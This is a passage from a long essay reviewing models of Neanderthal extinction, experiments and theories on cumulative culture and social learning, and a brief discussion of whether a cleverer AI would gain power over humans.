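The model is less plausible if there were more bands or less time. A population of 25,000 living in bands of 50 would make 500 bands. The number of turnovers needed grows in proportion, so each territory would have had to change hands about once a century, or about every 40 years if the overlap lasted only 5,000 years. Kolodny and Feldman also tried a version in which only neighbouring bands can take over a territory. With 500 bands, the typical territory changed hands 694 times before the Neanderthals were gone, or once every 17 years over a 12,000-year overlap. That rate is hard to believe, but it depends on the number of separate routes across Europe in the model, which they set somewhat arbitrarily at ten.

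If Neanderthals could also migrate to Africa, either species might disappear, but the one with more bands in its homeland would be more likely to survive. Its odds are roughly the square of the ratio of bands, so with twice as many bands in Africa as in Europe, *Homo sapiens* would be about four times as likely to survive as Neanderthals. Even when equal numbers of migrants went each way, Neanderthals prevailed in only about one simulation in ten if Africa had ten times as many bands.

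Chance can also outweigh an advantage if populations are small. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that a fitness difference of 0.01 percent would have had little effect, and that even a 1 percent difference might have had little effect if only a few hundred people were in contact. The cognitive gap that researchers have inferred from Neanderthal skulls is small, and nobody knows how much it would have affected survival, so it could have given either species an advantage without determining which one disappeared.

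### Too few to last

Vaesen and colleagues tested whether the Neanderthals were simply too few to survive, even without *Homo sapiens*. They used a program that conservation biologists use for endangered species, which follows each individual through birth, breeding and death. The simulated Neanderthals had the same birth intervals as living hunter-gatherers and similar death rates, so they had no inborn weakness. Such a population grows by only about 0.8 percent a year, which leaves little margin for losses.

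Inbreeding alone did not finish them off. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful recessive genes as living people do, only populations that started with 50 individuals ran any risk of dying out within 10,000 years. Allee effects were more dangerous. These are the difficulties of living in a thin population, such as finding a mate or enough partners for a hunt. The model counts only their effect on breeding:

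share of women giving birth in a year = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. When A is zero, a third of women give birth each year, so each has a child every three years on average. In a population of 1,000, raising A to 301 lengthens that interval to about four years, and the population died out in all ten simulations. With A at 200, the interval is 3.6 years, and the population died out in at least one of the ten simulations.

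Average birth intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so Vaesen and colleagues consider four years quite realistic. But some peoples with intervals that long have not died out. Presumably more of their children survive, and the same could have been true of Neanderthals. Nobody has measured A for any human population.

The model also has trouble explaining why Neanderthals, who had been few for some 400,000 years, disappeared just after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Vaesen and colleagues argue that a small population can last a very long time before dying out by chance, and that the newcomers may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. Research on the earlier climate fits the idea of fragmentation. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that Neanderthal numbers fell while the area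 that suited them stayed stable or grew, possibly because groups had become confined to poorer regions. But Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, cite evidence that Neanderthal numbers repeatedly recovered when conditions improved. In Germany they may have been at their highest just before *Homo sapiens* came.

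DNA evidence makes a slow genetic decline of the Neanderthals unlikely. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during roughly the last 12,000 years of the species (*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, 2026). They also obtained a high-quality genome, about 45,000 years old, from one of these Neanderthals, found in the cave of Goyet in Belgium. Harmful mutations accumulated in some other species before they went extinct, but on three measures the late Neanderthals had no significantly heavier burden of them than earlier Neanderthals. Their genetic diversity was low but not falling. The Goyet genome also lacks the signs of recent inbreeding found in older Neanderthals from Siberia, so these western groups were probably larger or in better contact with each other.

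Only five Neanderthal genomes of this quality exist, so a modest increase in harmful mutations could have gone undetected. The results also do not rule out Allee effects, since a shortage of partners would not necessarily be detectable in the genes. But the results do weaken the case that Neanderthals were already dying out on their own.

### Absorption through interbreeding

Neanderthals could also have disappeared as a distinct population without dying out in the ordinary sense. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025), small numbers of *Homo sapiens* keep joining Neanderthal groups and having children there. Each time, newcomers replace a fraction χ of the breeding adults. After j rounds of immigration, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left is

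(1 − χ)<sup>j</sup>

If newcomers make up 5 percent of each group once a century, half the Neanderthal variants are gone after about 1,400 years, and only about half a percent remain after 10,300 years. At 2 percent a century, reaching half a percent takes about 26,000 years. Amadei and colleagues conclude that newcomers making up between 0.8 and 8 percent of a group at a time would have been enough to replace almost all Neanderthal variants within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Replacement in this model requires only a much larger outside population that keeps supplying migrants, not an advantage in fitness.

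If this happened widely, the last Neanderthals should have had a lot of *Homo sapiens* ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA shows any recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. By contrast, all 13 sequenced *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back.

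Amadei and colleagues reply that by then most groups had already become genetically *Homo sapiens*, and that the individuals researchers still identify as Neanderthals came from the few isolated groups that had not. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, and the explanation becomes less convincing with each additional Neanderthal found to have no ancestry from this interbreeding. The children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among *Homo sapiens*, in which case interbreeding would have changed the remaining Neanderthals little.

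### Two equally able populations

Competition models usually start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each population has a carrying capacity, the number of people its land can support. Every rival uses up part of that capacity. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, let the carrying capacity depend on culture. In their model, larger populations are more likely to produce useful innovations, which allow the land to support more people. A population can therefore settle into either of two stable states, small with a low level of culture or large with a high one.

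Gilpin and colleagues considered two cases. In one, the species are equally good at learning, but *Homo sapiens* starts with a higher level of culture. In the other, *Homo sapiens* is better at learning. Either difference can allow a small group of newcomers to displace a larger resident population.

A later version by Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, shows the first case clearly. The two species are identical in growth rate, mobility and learning. A given area supports 20 people at low culture and 50 at high culture. High culture requires more than 13 people who have mastered some useful skill. Half the population has done so at any time, so the total must exceed 26. The competition coefficient is 0.5, so each rival uses up half as much of a population's resources as one of its own members.

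A population of 20 has only 10 skilled people. It cannot reach high culture, and without high culture it cannot grow past 20. A population of 50 has 25 skilled people and easily keeps what it has. Both would stay as they are indefinitely if they never met. If they do meet, with the newcomers at high culture, the arithmetic is as follows:

| | Newcomers at high culture | Residents at low culture |
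|---|---|---|
| People the land supports | 50 | 20 |
| Number at the start | 50 | 20 |
| Capacity used up by rivals | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Capacity left for themselves | 40 | none |

The newcomers may shrink to around 40 at first, but this is well above 26, so they keep their high culture. The newcomers alone use more than the land can support at low culture, so the residents decline even when only a few are left. Those last few decline at a quarter of the fastest rate at which people can multiply. If an unhindered population doubles every 15 years, as Kumata and colleagues assume for illustration, the remaining residents halve every 60 years. The newcomers then grow back to 50.

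The result depends on how much the two populations compete. If each rival took up 0.3 of a place instead of 0.5, the newcomers would use only 15 of the residents' 20 places, and a small resident population of five or six would survive. The residents die out only if this competition coefficient is greater than 20/50, or 0.4. The equations are the same for both species, so if the residents had been the ones with high culture, the newcomers would have died out instead.

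In the full simulation, the populations spread across a landscape, and replacement takes place in two waves. The first migrants into new territory are too few to maintain high culture, so they live alongside the residents, with about 13 of each. A second, dense population gradually fills the land, and the residents disappear only once it passes the threshold. With the illustrative figures, the first wave moves at almost 1 km a year and the second at about 0.2 km. This could explain why the two species overlapped in Europe for thousands of years before one vanished.

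A corridor narrower than about 30 km stops the second wave but not the first. People who leave it spread across the open land beyond, so their density falls below the threshold. High culture therefore gives these newcomers an advantage only where they are numerous enough to sustain it.

The model does not explain why *Homo sapiens* reached high culture first. It also assumes that the two species never learn from each other. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) says of the original version that it is unclear why Neanderthals would not have copied better techniques once they saw them.

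### A difference in learning ability

Intelligence plays a larger part in the second case of Gilpin's model. In the later versions, the share of people who have mastered the skill depends on how quickly people acquire and lose it. Wakano and colleagues interpret a higher share as greater learning ability, though it could also mean that the skill is easier to learn.

Suppose that in the example above two thirds of *Homo sapiens* had the skill at any time, compared with half of Neanderthals. A *Homo sapiens* population of 20 would then have just over 13 skilled people, enough to reach high culture without any luck and grow to 50. A Neanderthal population of 20 would stay that size unless something else raised it above 26. A moderate difference in learning ability would therefore produce a large difference in numbers before the two species met.

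A small lead in intelligence could plausibly matter a great deal in this way. This supports more than the weak reading of the premise, because the lead itself creates the advantage in numbers. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. If it were 30 instead of 26, the same improvement in learning would lower it only to 22.5, and a population of 20 would still be stuck below it. Good luck or better land could also have pushed one population over the threshold, and its victory would look the same afterwards.

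### A simulation that needs an advantage

Some models can explain the replacement only if *Homo sapiens* had an advantage. In 2020 the climate scientist Axel Timmermann published a supercomputer simulation that combined changing climate, interbreeding and competition. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, only competition, with *Homo sapiens* as the stronger competitor, could account for the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. Abrupt climate shifts and interbreeding could not explain it.

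Much of the apparent disagreement with Kolodny and Feldman comes from different assumptions. Extinction takes 5,000 years in Timmermann's simulation, while their main test allowed 12,000, which gave drift more time to eliminate a population. His simulation also tracks average population densities and leaves out random deaths of whole bands. In such a model, two identical populations that only partly compete will coexist, so one can disappear only if something favours the other.

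A population can be a stronger competitor without being more intelligent. Higher birth rates or greater resistance to disease would have much the same effect in the equations as better planning. If the overlap was in fact short, Timmermann's result is evidence that *Homo sapiens* had some advantage, but it doesn't show what that advantage was.

### Population size and competition are not rival causes

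Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, think it is a mistake to sort explanations of the extinction into climate, competition and demography (the size, structure and movement of populations) as if each could have acted alone. Researchers often do this, and the paper compares it to listing crowding and urbanization as separate causes of the rapid spread of the Black Death. Europeans lived in crowded conditions because they had moved to towns, so nobody could have changed one without changing the other.

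Similarly, a demographic cause of the Neanderthals' decline could itself have been an effect of the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. If Neanderthal women had children less often, for example, they may have been short of food, perhaps because *Homo sapiens* was hunting the same animals. *Homo sapiens* may also have isolated Neanderthal groups from each other, as Vaesen suggests.

Currie and Meneganzin also argue that Kolodny and Feldman's model is not neutral, because Africa can support more bands, which is a fact about the environment. This criticism applies to the version with two-way migration. With one-way migration, the Neanderthals disappear even if Africa is the smaller region, but then the direction of migration needs explaining. *Homo sapiens* may have moved north because it could live in more kinds of habitat, or Neanderthals may have stayed out of Africa because the people there kept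 them out, and either explanation would mean the model contains a hidden advantage for *Homo sapiens*.

Mountain gorillas show that small numbers do not by themselves doom a population. They have been declining for about 100,000 years and have very little genetic diversity, but they have survived for thousands of generations. Conservationists worry about them now because of a more recent and steeper decline, which probably reflects poaching and human encroachment on their habitat. If they disappeared, the explanation should include human activity as well as their small numbers.

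Currie and Meneganzin accept that pure bad luck would be a separate explanation, but deny that it deserves any priority. Kolodny and Feldman had argued that researchers should prefer the neutral model from the outset because it is simpler, but a model based only on competition is just as simple. The neutral model is one hypothesis among several, and failing to reject it is no reason to believe it.

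### Several models, one extinction

A model in which the Neanderthals disappear in about the right time shows that its causes could have been sufficient, but not that they actually operated. Models with very different causes can produce this result, partly because the evidence constrains them so loosely that a single extinction is not hard to reproduce. Estimates of the Neanderthal population differ by a factor of 14, estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped range from about 5,000 years to well over 10,000, and nobody knows how often bands died out.

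The Neanderthals' extinction is not in itself evidence that the more intelligent population won. Many researchers have assumed that *Homo sapiens* must have had an advantage because it replaced them, and have tried only to identify it. But Kolodny and Feldman's model shows that replacement can happen without an advantage, and Kumata's shows that a decisive advantage can arise between populations of equal ability. These models leave out intelligence, so they also cannot show that it made no difference.

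Specialists seem to give intelligence a fairly small role. In a 2021 survey that Currie and Meneganzin discuss, palaeoanthropologists rated possible causes of the extinction from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest, averaging 4.4. Social advantages of *Homo sapiens* averaged 3.2 and cognitive advantages 2.2, the second-lowest of the eleven causes listed. Opinions varied widely, and "population size" is an ambiguous answer, because every extinction is a fall in population size.

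Further evidence could help distinguish between the models. In some neutral simulations, *Homo sapiens* becomes common in Europe and then almost disappears before finally taking over. This would be very unlikely if it had a strong advantage, so traces of such a large early population would be evidence against a strong advantage. In the competition models with culture, dense populations with better techniques arrive before the local Neanderthals disappear. Kolodny and Feldman suspect that they arrived afterwards. They note that the two species made indistinguishable tools in the Levant before the replacement, and that the full range of later techniques appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years after it. If they are right, the richer culture resulted from the expansion and cannot have caused it.

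## Learning from others and individual cleverness

In some models of Neanderthal replacement, the population with the richer culture displaces its neighbours even though neither is cleverer. Many anthropologists similarly attribute human success in general to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. It depends on social learning, which is acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others instead of working it out alone. If these anthropologists are right, humans control what happens to gorillas because they inherited guns, fences and farms, and a clever human without that inheritance would control very little.

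The best-known statement of this view is *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). The paper accepts that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but argues that no human is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even a single habitat. In the central Canadian Arctic, for example, winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C and there are no trees. The Inuit sewed layered clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness. They burned seal fat in carved stone lamps and strengthened their short bows with sinew because they had no suitable wood. A newcomer working alone would have to invent most of this before freezing or starving. Other animals have traditions too, but Boyd and colleagues know of none that has built up into something an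 individual could not learn alone.

### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

Researchers can't strand people in a desert to see what they work out, but they can study explorers who became stranded. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) uses the example of Robert Burke and William Wills. In December 1860 they left a depot at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, with John King, Charles Gray, several camels and food for twelve weeks. They reached the swamps of the north coast in February, but the return took longer than planned and Gray died on the way. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the other three got back to the depot on 21 April 1861, about nine hours after the men waiting there had given up and left.

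Burke, Wills and King soon had to live off the land, where the local Yandruwandha people had plenty to eat. They failed to trap birds and rats, and could not work out how to catch the fish in the creek. They noticed that the Yandruwandha made bread from a fern called nardoo, and began eating it themselves. But they did not know how to prepare the plant to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died around the end of June, malnourished and suffering from beriberi, which is caused by a lack of this vitamin. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

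Henrich and McElreath stress how well prepared the men were, but the museum's account describes Burke as having no experience of exploration and no skill in surveying or navigation. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* adds that he hated depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food, although his party could have learned from them how to prepare nardoo. So bad judgement was partly to blame for the deaths. Still, in two months, three adults with ordinary human brains failed to discover what was common knowledge among the people around them.

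Two expeditions to the same Arctic island make a better comparison. John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice off King William Island in 1846, with a large library and three years' food. When the food ran short, the crews set out on foot, and everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on that island for centuries, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903, spent two winters there and sought out the Netsilik. They taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived. Amundsen had only a handful of men to feed, while Franklin had more than a hundred, so learning from the Netsilik may not explain the whole difference. But Amundsen's men probably didn't survive because they were more intelligent.

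These cases show that individual intelligence is not enough to live well in a strange place, but learning from others also takes intelligence. A chimpanzee could live beside the Yandruwandha all its life without learning to prepare nardoo.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace makes the same argument about power in general. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can also use banks, instant messaging and other tools to coordinate with strangers, whereas Alice can at best hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace writes that without this inheritance, human-level intelligence achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

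Grace concludes that a single human is the wrong standard of comparison for a machine. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann among them, so we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to design better weapons than a whole society can. But she thinks AI systems could probably draw on humanity's stock of knowledge too, in which case they might compete with humans even more successfully than the usual argument implies.

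The example shows how much accumulated knowledge matters when two people are about equally intelligent, or even when the one with less knowledge is more intelligent, but it doesn't show where that knowledge came from. Grace acknowledges that much of Bob's power probably came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also needs a human brain to use what he inherited, so a chimpanzee that moved into his house would not gain his power.

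### What toddlers do better than apes

If humans owe their success to a special ability to learn from others, this ability should appear before children start school. If humans are instead more intelligent in general, young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, following a gaze, and understanding a pointing gesture.

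| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, share correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, share correct | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, and children were better at three other tasks about cause and effect. The children did far better on the social tasks.

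The experimenter was always a human, which may have made the social tasks easier for children than for apes. The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten, so it cannot show that adult humans lack a general advantage. Herrmann and colleagues think that adults have many abilities that apes lack, but that they acquire most of them by absorbing their group's knowledge.

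Boyd and colleagues describe another experiment in which chimpanzees look like the cleverer species. An adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Chimpanzees mostly leave these out, while children copy them. The chimpanzees' method is more efficient with a simple box. But a learner who drops every step that seems pointless would also drop the treatment of nardoo, which has no visible effect.

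### When copying makes nobody better off

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model that copying does not necessarily make a population more successful, even though it spares people the work of finding things out for themselves.

Suppose knowing the right behaviour, such as which mushrooms are safe to eat, earns 10 points. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but lose 2 points in the process, so they score 8. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation and lose no points by doing so. In each generation, there is a 10 percent chance that the environment changes and makes all the old behaviour useless.

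A copier succeeds only if the environment has not changed and the person they copied had the right behaviour. Call the chance of change u, the share of copiers in the population p, and the share of copiers who have the right behaviour s. The person they copied was an individual learner with probability 1 − p, and therefore right, or another copier with probability p, and right with probability s. So

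s = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × s]

which gives

s = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − u)p]

With the numbers above, the scores are:

| Share of copiers | Copiers score | Individual learners score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 56% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 6.9 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

When copiers are rare, nearly all of them imitate someone who has just checked the facts. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, so their information is older and more often wrong. Copying spreads as long as copiers score higher than individual learners. In this example, it stops spreading when copiers make up 56 percent of the population and everyone scores 8, the same as if nobody had ever copied. Henrich and McElreath report that the result holds in more complicated models, including some where copiers can recognize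 individual learners and prefer to imitate them.

Social learning alone cannot explain why humans spread across the world. Copiers in Rogers' model use information that others worked to acquire and contribute none of their own. Culture can raise everyone's success only if it also helps people produce useful knowledge.

### How culture can raise everyone's success

Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways in which this could happen. The simplest is that people copy selectively. Suppose that in the example above, half the population happens to get clear evidence and would lose only 1 point by learning the right behaviour, while the other half would lose 3. If everyone learned alone, the average score would still be 8. If only the lucky half learn alone and the rest copy, the learners score 9 and the copiers score 8.2, so the average rises to 8.6. Nobody gains by switching, since an unlucky person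 who learned alone would score only 7.

Improvements can also accumulate. Making a decent bow slightly better is much easier than designing a good one from nothing. Animals that cannot copy have to start again in every generation, while people start with the bow that earlier generations improved. In the example, if this head start reduced the points lost to individual learning from 2 to 1.5, individual learners would score 8.5, and copying would spread until copiers scored 8.5 too.

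Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful. Someone who notices that an uncle's bow shoots further may copy its thickness, its taper and the way he attached the sinew, though only the sinew matters. If they then add a feature from another good hunter's bow, they may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without understanding or inventing anything.

West Greenland hunters developed the kayak keel through a mixture of reasoning and luck. Around 1824 they wanted to use guns from their kayaks, but the boats veered off course before the hunters could aim. A respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate anyway, made it badly, and hid it under the waterline out of embarrassment. There it happened to keep the kayak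 steady, and other hunters refined it over the next fifty years.

### A tournament of learning strategies

Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested a far wider range of strategies than theorists had analysed. They offered €10,000 for the best computer strategy for learning in a changing world, and received 104 entries. The simulated world contained 100 possible behaviours. Most were worth little and a few were worth a lot, and their values changed occasionally. In each round an agent could try an unfamiliar behaviour and learn its true value, observe another agent's behaviour with some risk of error, or perform a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn points. Agents with higher average scores left more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

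The best strategies almost always learned by observing, even though learning alone took no more time and was more accurate. The winner, discountmachine, hardly ever learned alone. Copying worked well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Observers therefore saw behaviours that other agents had already selected, while an agent that experimented drew at random from a list of mostly poor behaviours.

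Rendell and colleagues scored each strategy by how common it became, so their result shows that copying spreads, as Rogers' model also predicts, but not that it makes a population better off. Agents also could not improve a behaviour, so the tournament did not test cumulative culture. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) reports a later tournament in which agents could improve behaviours, and finds that complex products of collective effort favour blind copying and conformity.

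Discountmachine also gave less weight to older information. Successful strategies generally held off learning until payoffs had dropped, a sign that the world had changed. Entries that spent too long learning before they began to collect payoffs did badly. Even where copying works well, an agent has to judge when to copy and how far to trust what it has seen.

### A wheel that improved

Bows and kayaks may have improved without anyone understanding why, but the archaeological record cannot show what their makers were thinking. Three teams have studied the question in the laboratory, and *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares their results. In these experiments, participants adjust four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. Each participant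 has five attempts, then passes their last two settings and results to the next person in a chain of five.

The first of these experiments involved 14 chains of students in Lille, France. The first people in the chains finished with wheels that took about 29 seconds, and the fifth people with wheels that took about 25, close to the best possible time of 23. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first people got 4.6 right on average and the fifth 4.5, so understanding, on this measure, did not improve along with the wheels.

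In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this made little difference to the speed of the wheels. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is at the start, and only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse.

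Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and interpreted it differently. They scored each written theory from 0 to 4 and found that scores rose by about 0.4 with each of the first four people in a chain. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but answers to the ten questions were associated with neither. They argue that the questions are a poor test because they ask participants to compare pictures, when what participants had practised was building wheels. A team in Lyon had also concluded that technical reasoning matters.

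There are 20,736 ways to set the weights, but each chain had only 25 attempts. Participants mostly tried sensible settings from the start, and the Lille team accepts that this sped up the improvement. The experiments support the claim that people can improve a device well beyond what they can explain, but they don't show that people with no feel for how objects move could have done the same.

### Tasmania and the size of populations

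If technology depends on what a population remembers, a small or isolated population should have trouble keeping it. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are the best-documented example. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them. They went without them for about forty years, and their population fell, although fish were plentiful in nearby streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they adopted them at once and their population recovered. Boyd and colleagues take this as evidence that even people who know a solution exists may be unable to reinvent it.

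Tasmania is a more famous case, and a more disputed one. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia its people seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and when Europeans arrived they had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Australians. In 2004 Joseph Henrich explained this with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and a few learners do better than their model. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. In each generation average skill changes by

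−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. If N is too small, the skill declines. A skill whose typical loss is 8 times the spread needs about 1,700 people to maintain it. One whose loss is 9 times the spread needs about 4,600. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep the easier skill but would gradually lose the harder one.

The formula can also account for intelligence, since better learners lose less when they copy, which lowers α. If that brings the ratio down from 9 to 8, the skill needs only about 37 percent as many people, so a modest improvement in learning ability has the same effect as nearly tripling the population.

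In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that such models link population size to technology only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One doubtful condition is that everyone can identify and copy the best performer. If children learn only from their own parents, the term ln N drops out of Henrich's formula, so population size has no effect. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them, and one island is too little evidence to settle whether population size affects technology.

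Comparisons across many societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity* (Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues, 2016) reviews several statistical studies of hunter-gatherers in which environmental risk predicted tool complexity but population size did not. Among Oceanic islands with similar environments, however, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that population size matters most where environments are similar.

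They also built a simulation that limits how many techniques a population can imagine, and they treat this limit as partly genetic. If the limit is high, each increase in population adds techniques, but if it is low, the number of techniques soon levels off even as the population keeps growing. A large population of limited minds may therefore have no more culture than a much smaller one. Population size and cognitive capacity each make the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to ask which of them produced human technology.

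Laboratory studies give qualified support to the link with population size. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reports that improvements are more likely to build up in larger groups and in partially connected groups, perhaps because subgroups try different things before sharing them. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, also emphasize how people are connected. Hunter-gatherers live with many unrelated people and often move between camps, so a technique can spread much further than it would among apes. This may be why a few thousand people in regular contact can keep skills that the same number in isolated bands would lose.

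### Reasoning, language and cooperation

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker defends a rival account that gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they build mental models of how things work and use them to devise traps, weapons and poisons within a single lifetime, faster than prey or plants can evolve defences. In his account, language and cooperation evolved together with this ability because each makes the others more valuable. Knowing how to make a trap is more useful to someone who can trade that knowledge for a favour, and language lets people share knowledge without losing it.

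Both accounts give culture an important role, and they disagree mainly about how much people understand of what they pass on. Boyd and colleagues object that Pinker's side overlooks Rogers' result by assuming that easy copying is enough to make useful knowledge accumulate. But a copier who understands the reasons for a technique can notice when it has stopped working and adapt it, which the copiers in Rogers' model cannot do. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) makes the related point that people who follow a procedure without knowing why it works will succeed as long as nothing changes, but may be helpless when the usual material runs out.

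Reasoning would probably also have ruined some techniques. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste are dangerous over the years. A clever cook who shortened the process would notice nothing wrong for a long time, so it would seem sensible to conclude that the extra steps were useless.

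However, the same paper says that individual intelligence plays a key role in building up traditions, because someone has to invent the variants and choose among them. It claims that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things far beyond what any single genius could. So even leading advocates of the cultural account think intelligence mattered.

Copying well and inventing well also seem to draw on some of the same abilities. Henrich and McElreath report that primate species with larger brains for their body size show more social learning, innovation and tool use, and that these three tend to occur together. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) found that reasoning about cause and effect probably helped people in a basket-making experiment both to invent designs and to work out how others had made theirs. *Feature-based reward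 learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that a general mechanism for learning from rewards can explain several rules, such as copying the majority or the successful, that researchers had treated as separate specialized instincts.

Skilled people in programming contests use both learning from others and their own cleverness. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) analysed contests in which everyone could see and reuse earlier entries. At least half the code was new in only 3.8 percent of entries, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry. The contestants advanced mostly by making small changes to the best existing solution. But they had to understand a program to know which line to change, so the low share of new code doesn't mean that their intelligence contributed little.

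### Just clever enough for culture

A third view combines the two accounts. Human ancestors may have needed only slightly more intelligence than other apes to cross a threshold beyond which knowledge could accumulate. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this threshold was complex language, which humans were just intelligent enough to develop and which then let billions of people combine their ideas. Chimpanzees might be able to take each of the small steps that led to the gun, but they have no way to pass them on.

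The threshold view explains how a modest difference in minds could lead to an enormous difference in power, and it helps explain why cumulative culture is so rare. A brain that can copy complicated techniques takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and it is little use to an animal whose neighbours have no complicated techniques to copy. A species may therefore have to become good at copying for some other reason before culture can start to build up.

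If the view is right, the gap between humans and gorillas is a poor guide to what still greater intelligence would achieve. Humans gained something that gorillas lack entirely, and an agent cleverer than humans would not necessarily gain anything comparable. Its advantage over humans might be more like that of a very clever person over an ordinary one, since both can already learn from everyone else.

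But intelligence can still matter above a threshold. In Henrich's model, any improvement in learning ability, at any level, lowers the number of people needed to sustain a given skill. In Fogarty's simulation, raising the limit on what people can imagine lets a large population accumulate more. Chimpanzees also seem to lack more than language. The apes in Herrmann's study did poorly at copying solutions and reading intentions, even though they had grown up in close contact with humans.

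The threshold view explains the case of the Neanderthals less well, since they made glue and fitted clothing and had presumably crossed any such threshold themselves. It also does not explain why *Homo sapiens* took more than 200,000 years to expand into most of the world's habitats. Knowledge has to accumulate before it gives anyone much power, and for most of that time people may have been too few and too isolated from one another for it to accumulate quickly. An observer 100,000 years ago who knew exactly how intelligent humans were would have had little reason to predict that they would one day decide the fate of gorillas.

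## What a larger brain costs and when it pays

Most animals have small brains, even after hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If greater intelligence reliably gave an animal power over its rivals, one might expect most species to be highly intelligent by now. The usual explanation for why they aren't is that, for most animals, a large brain's disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

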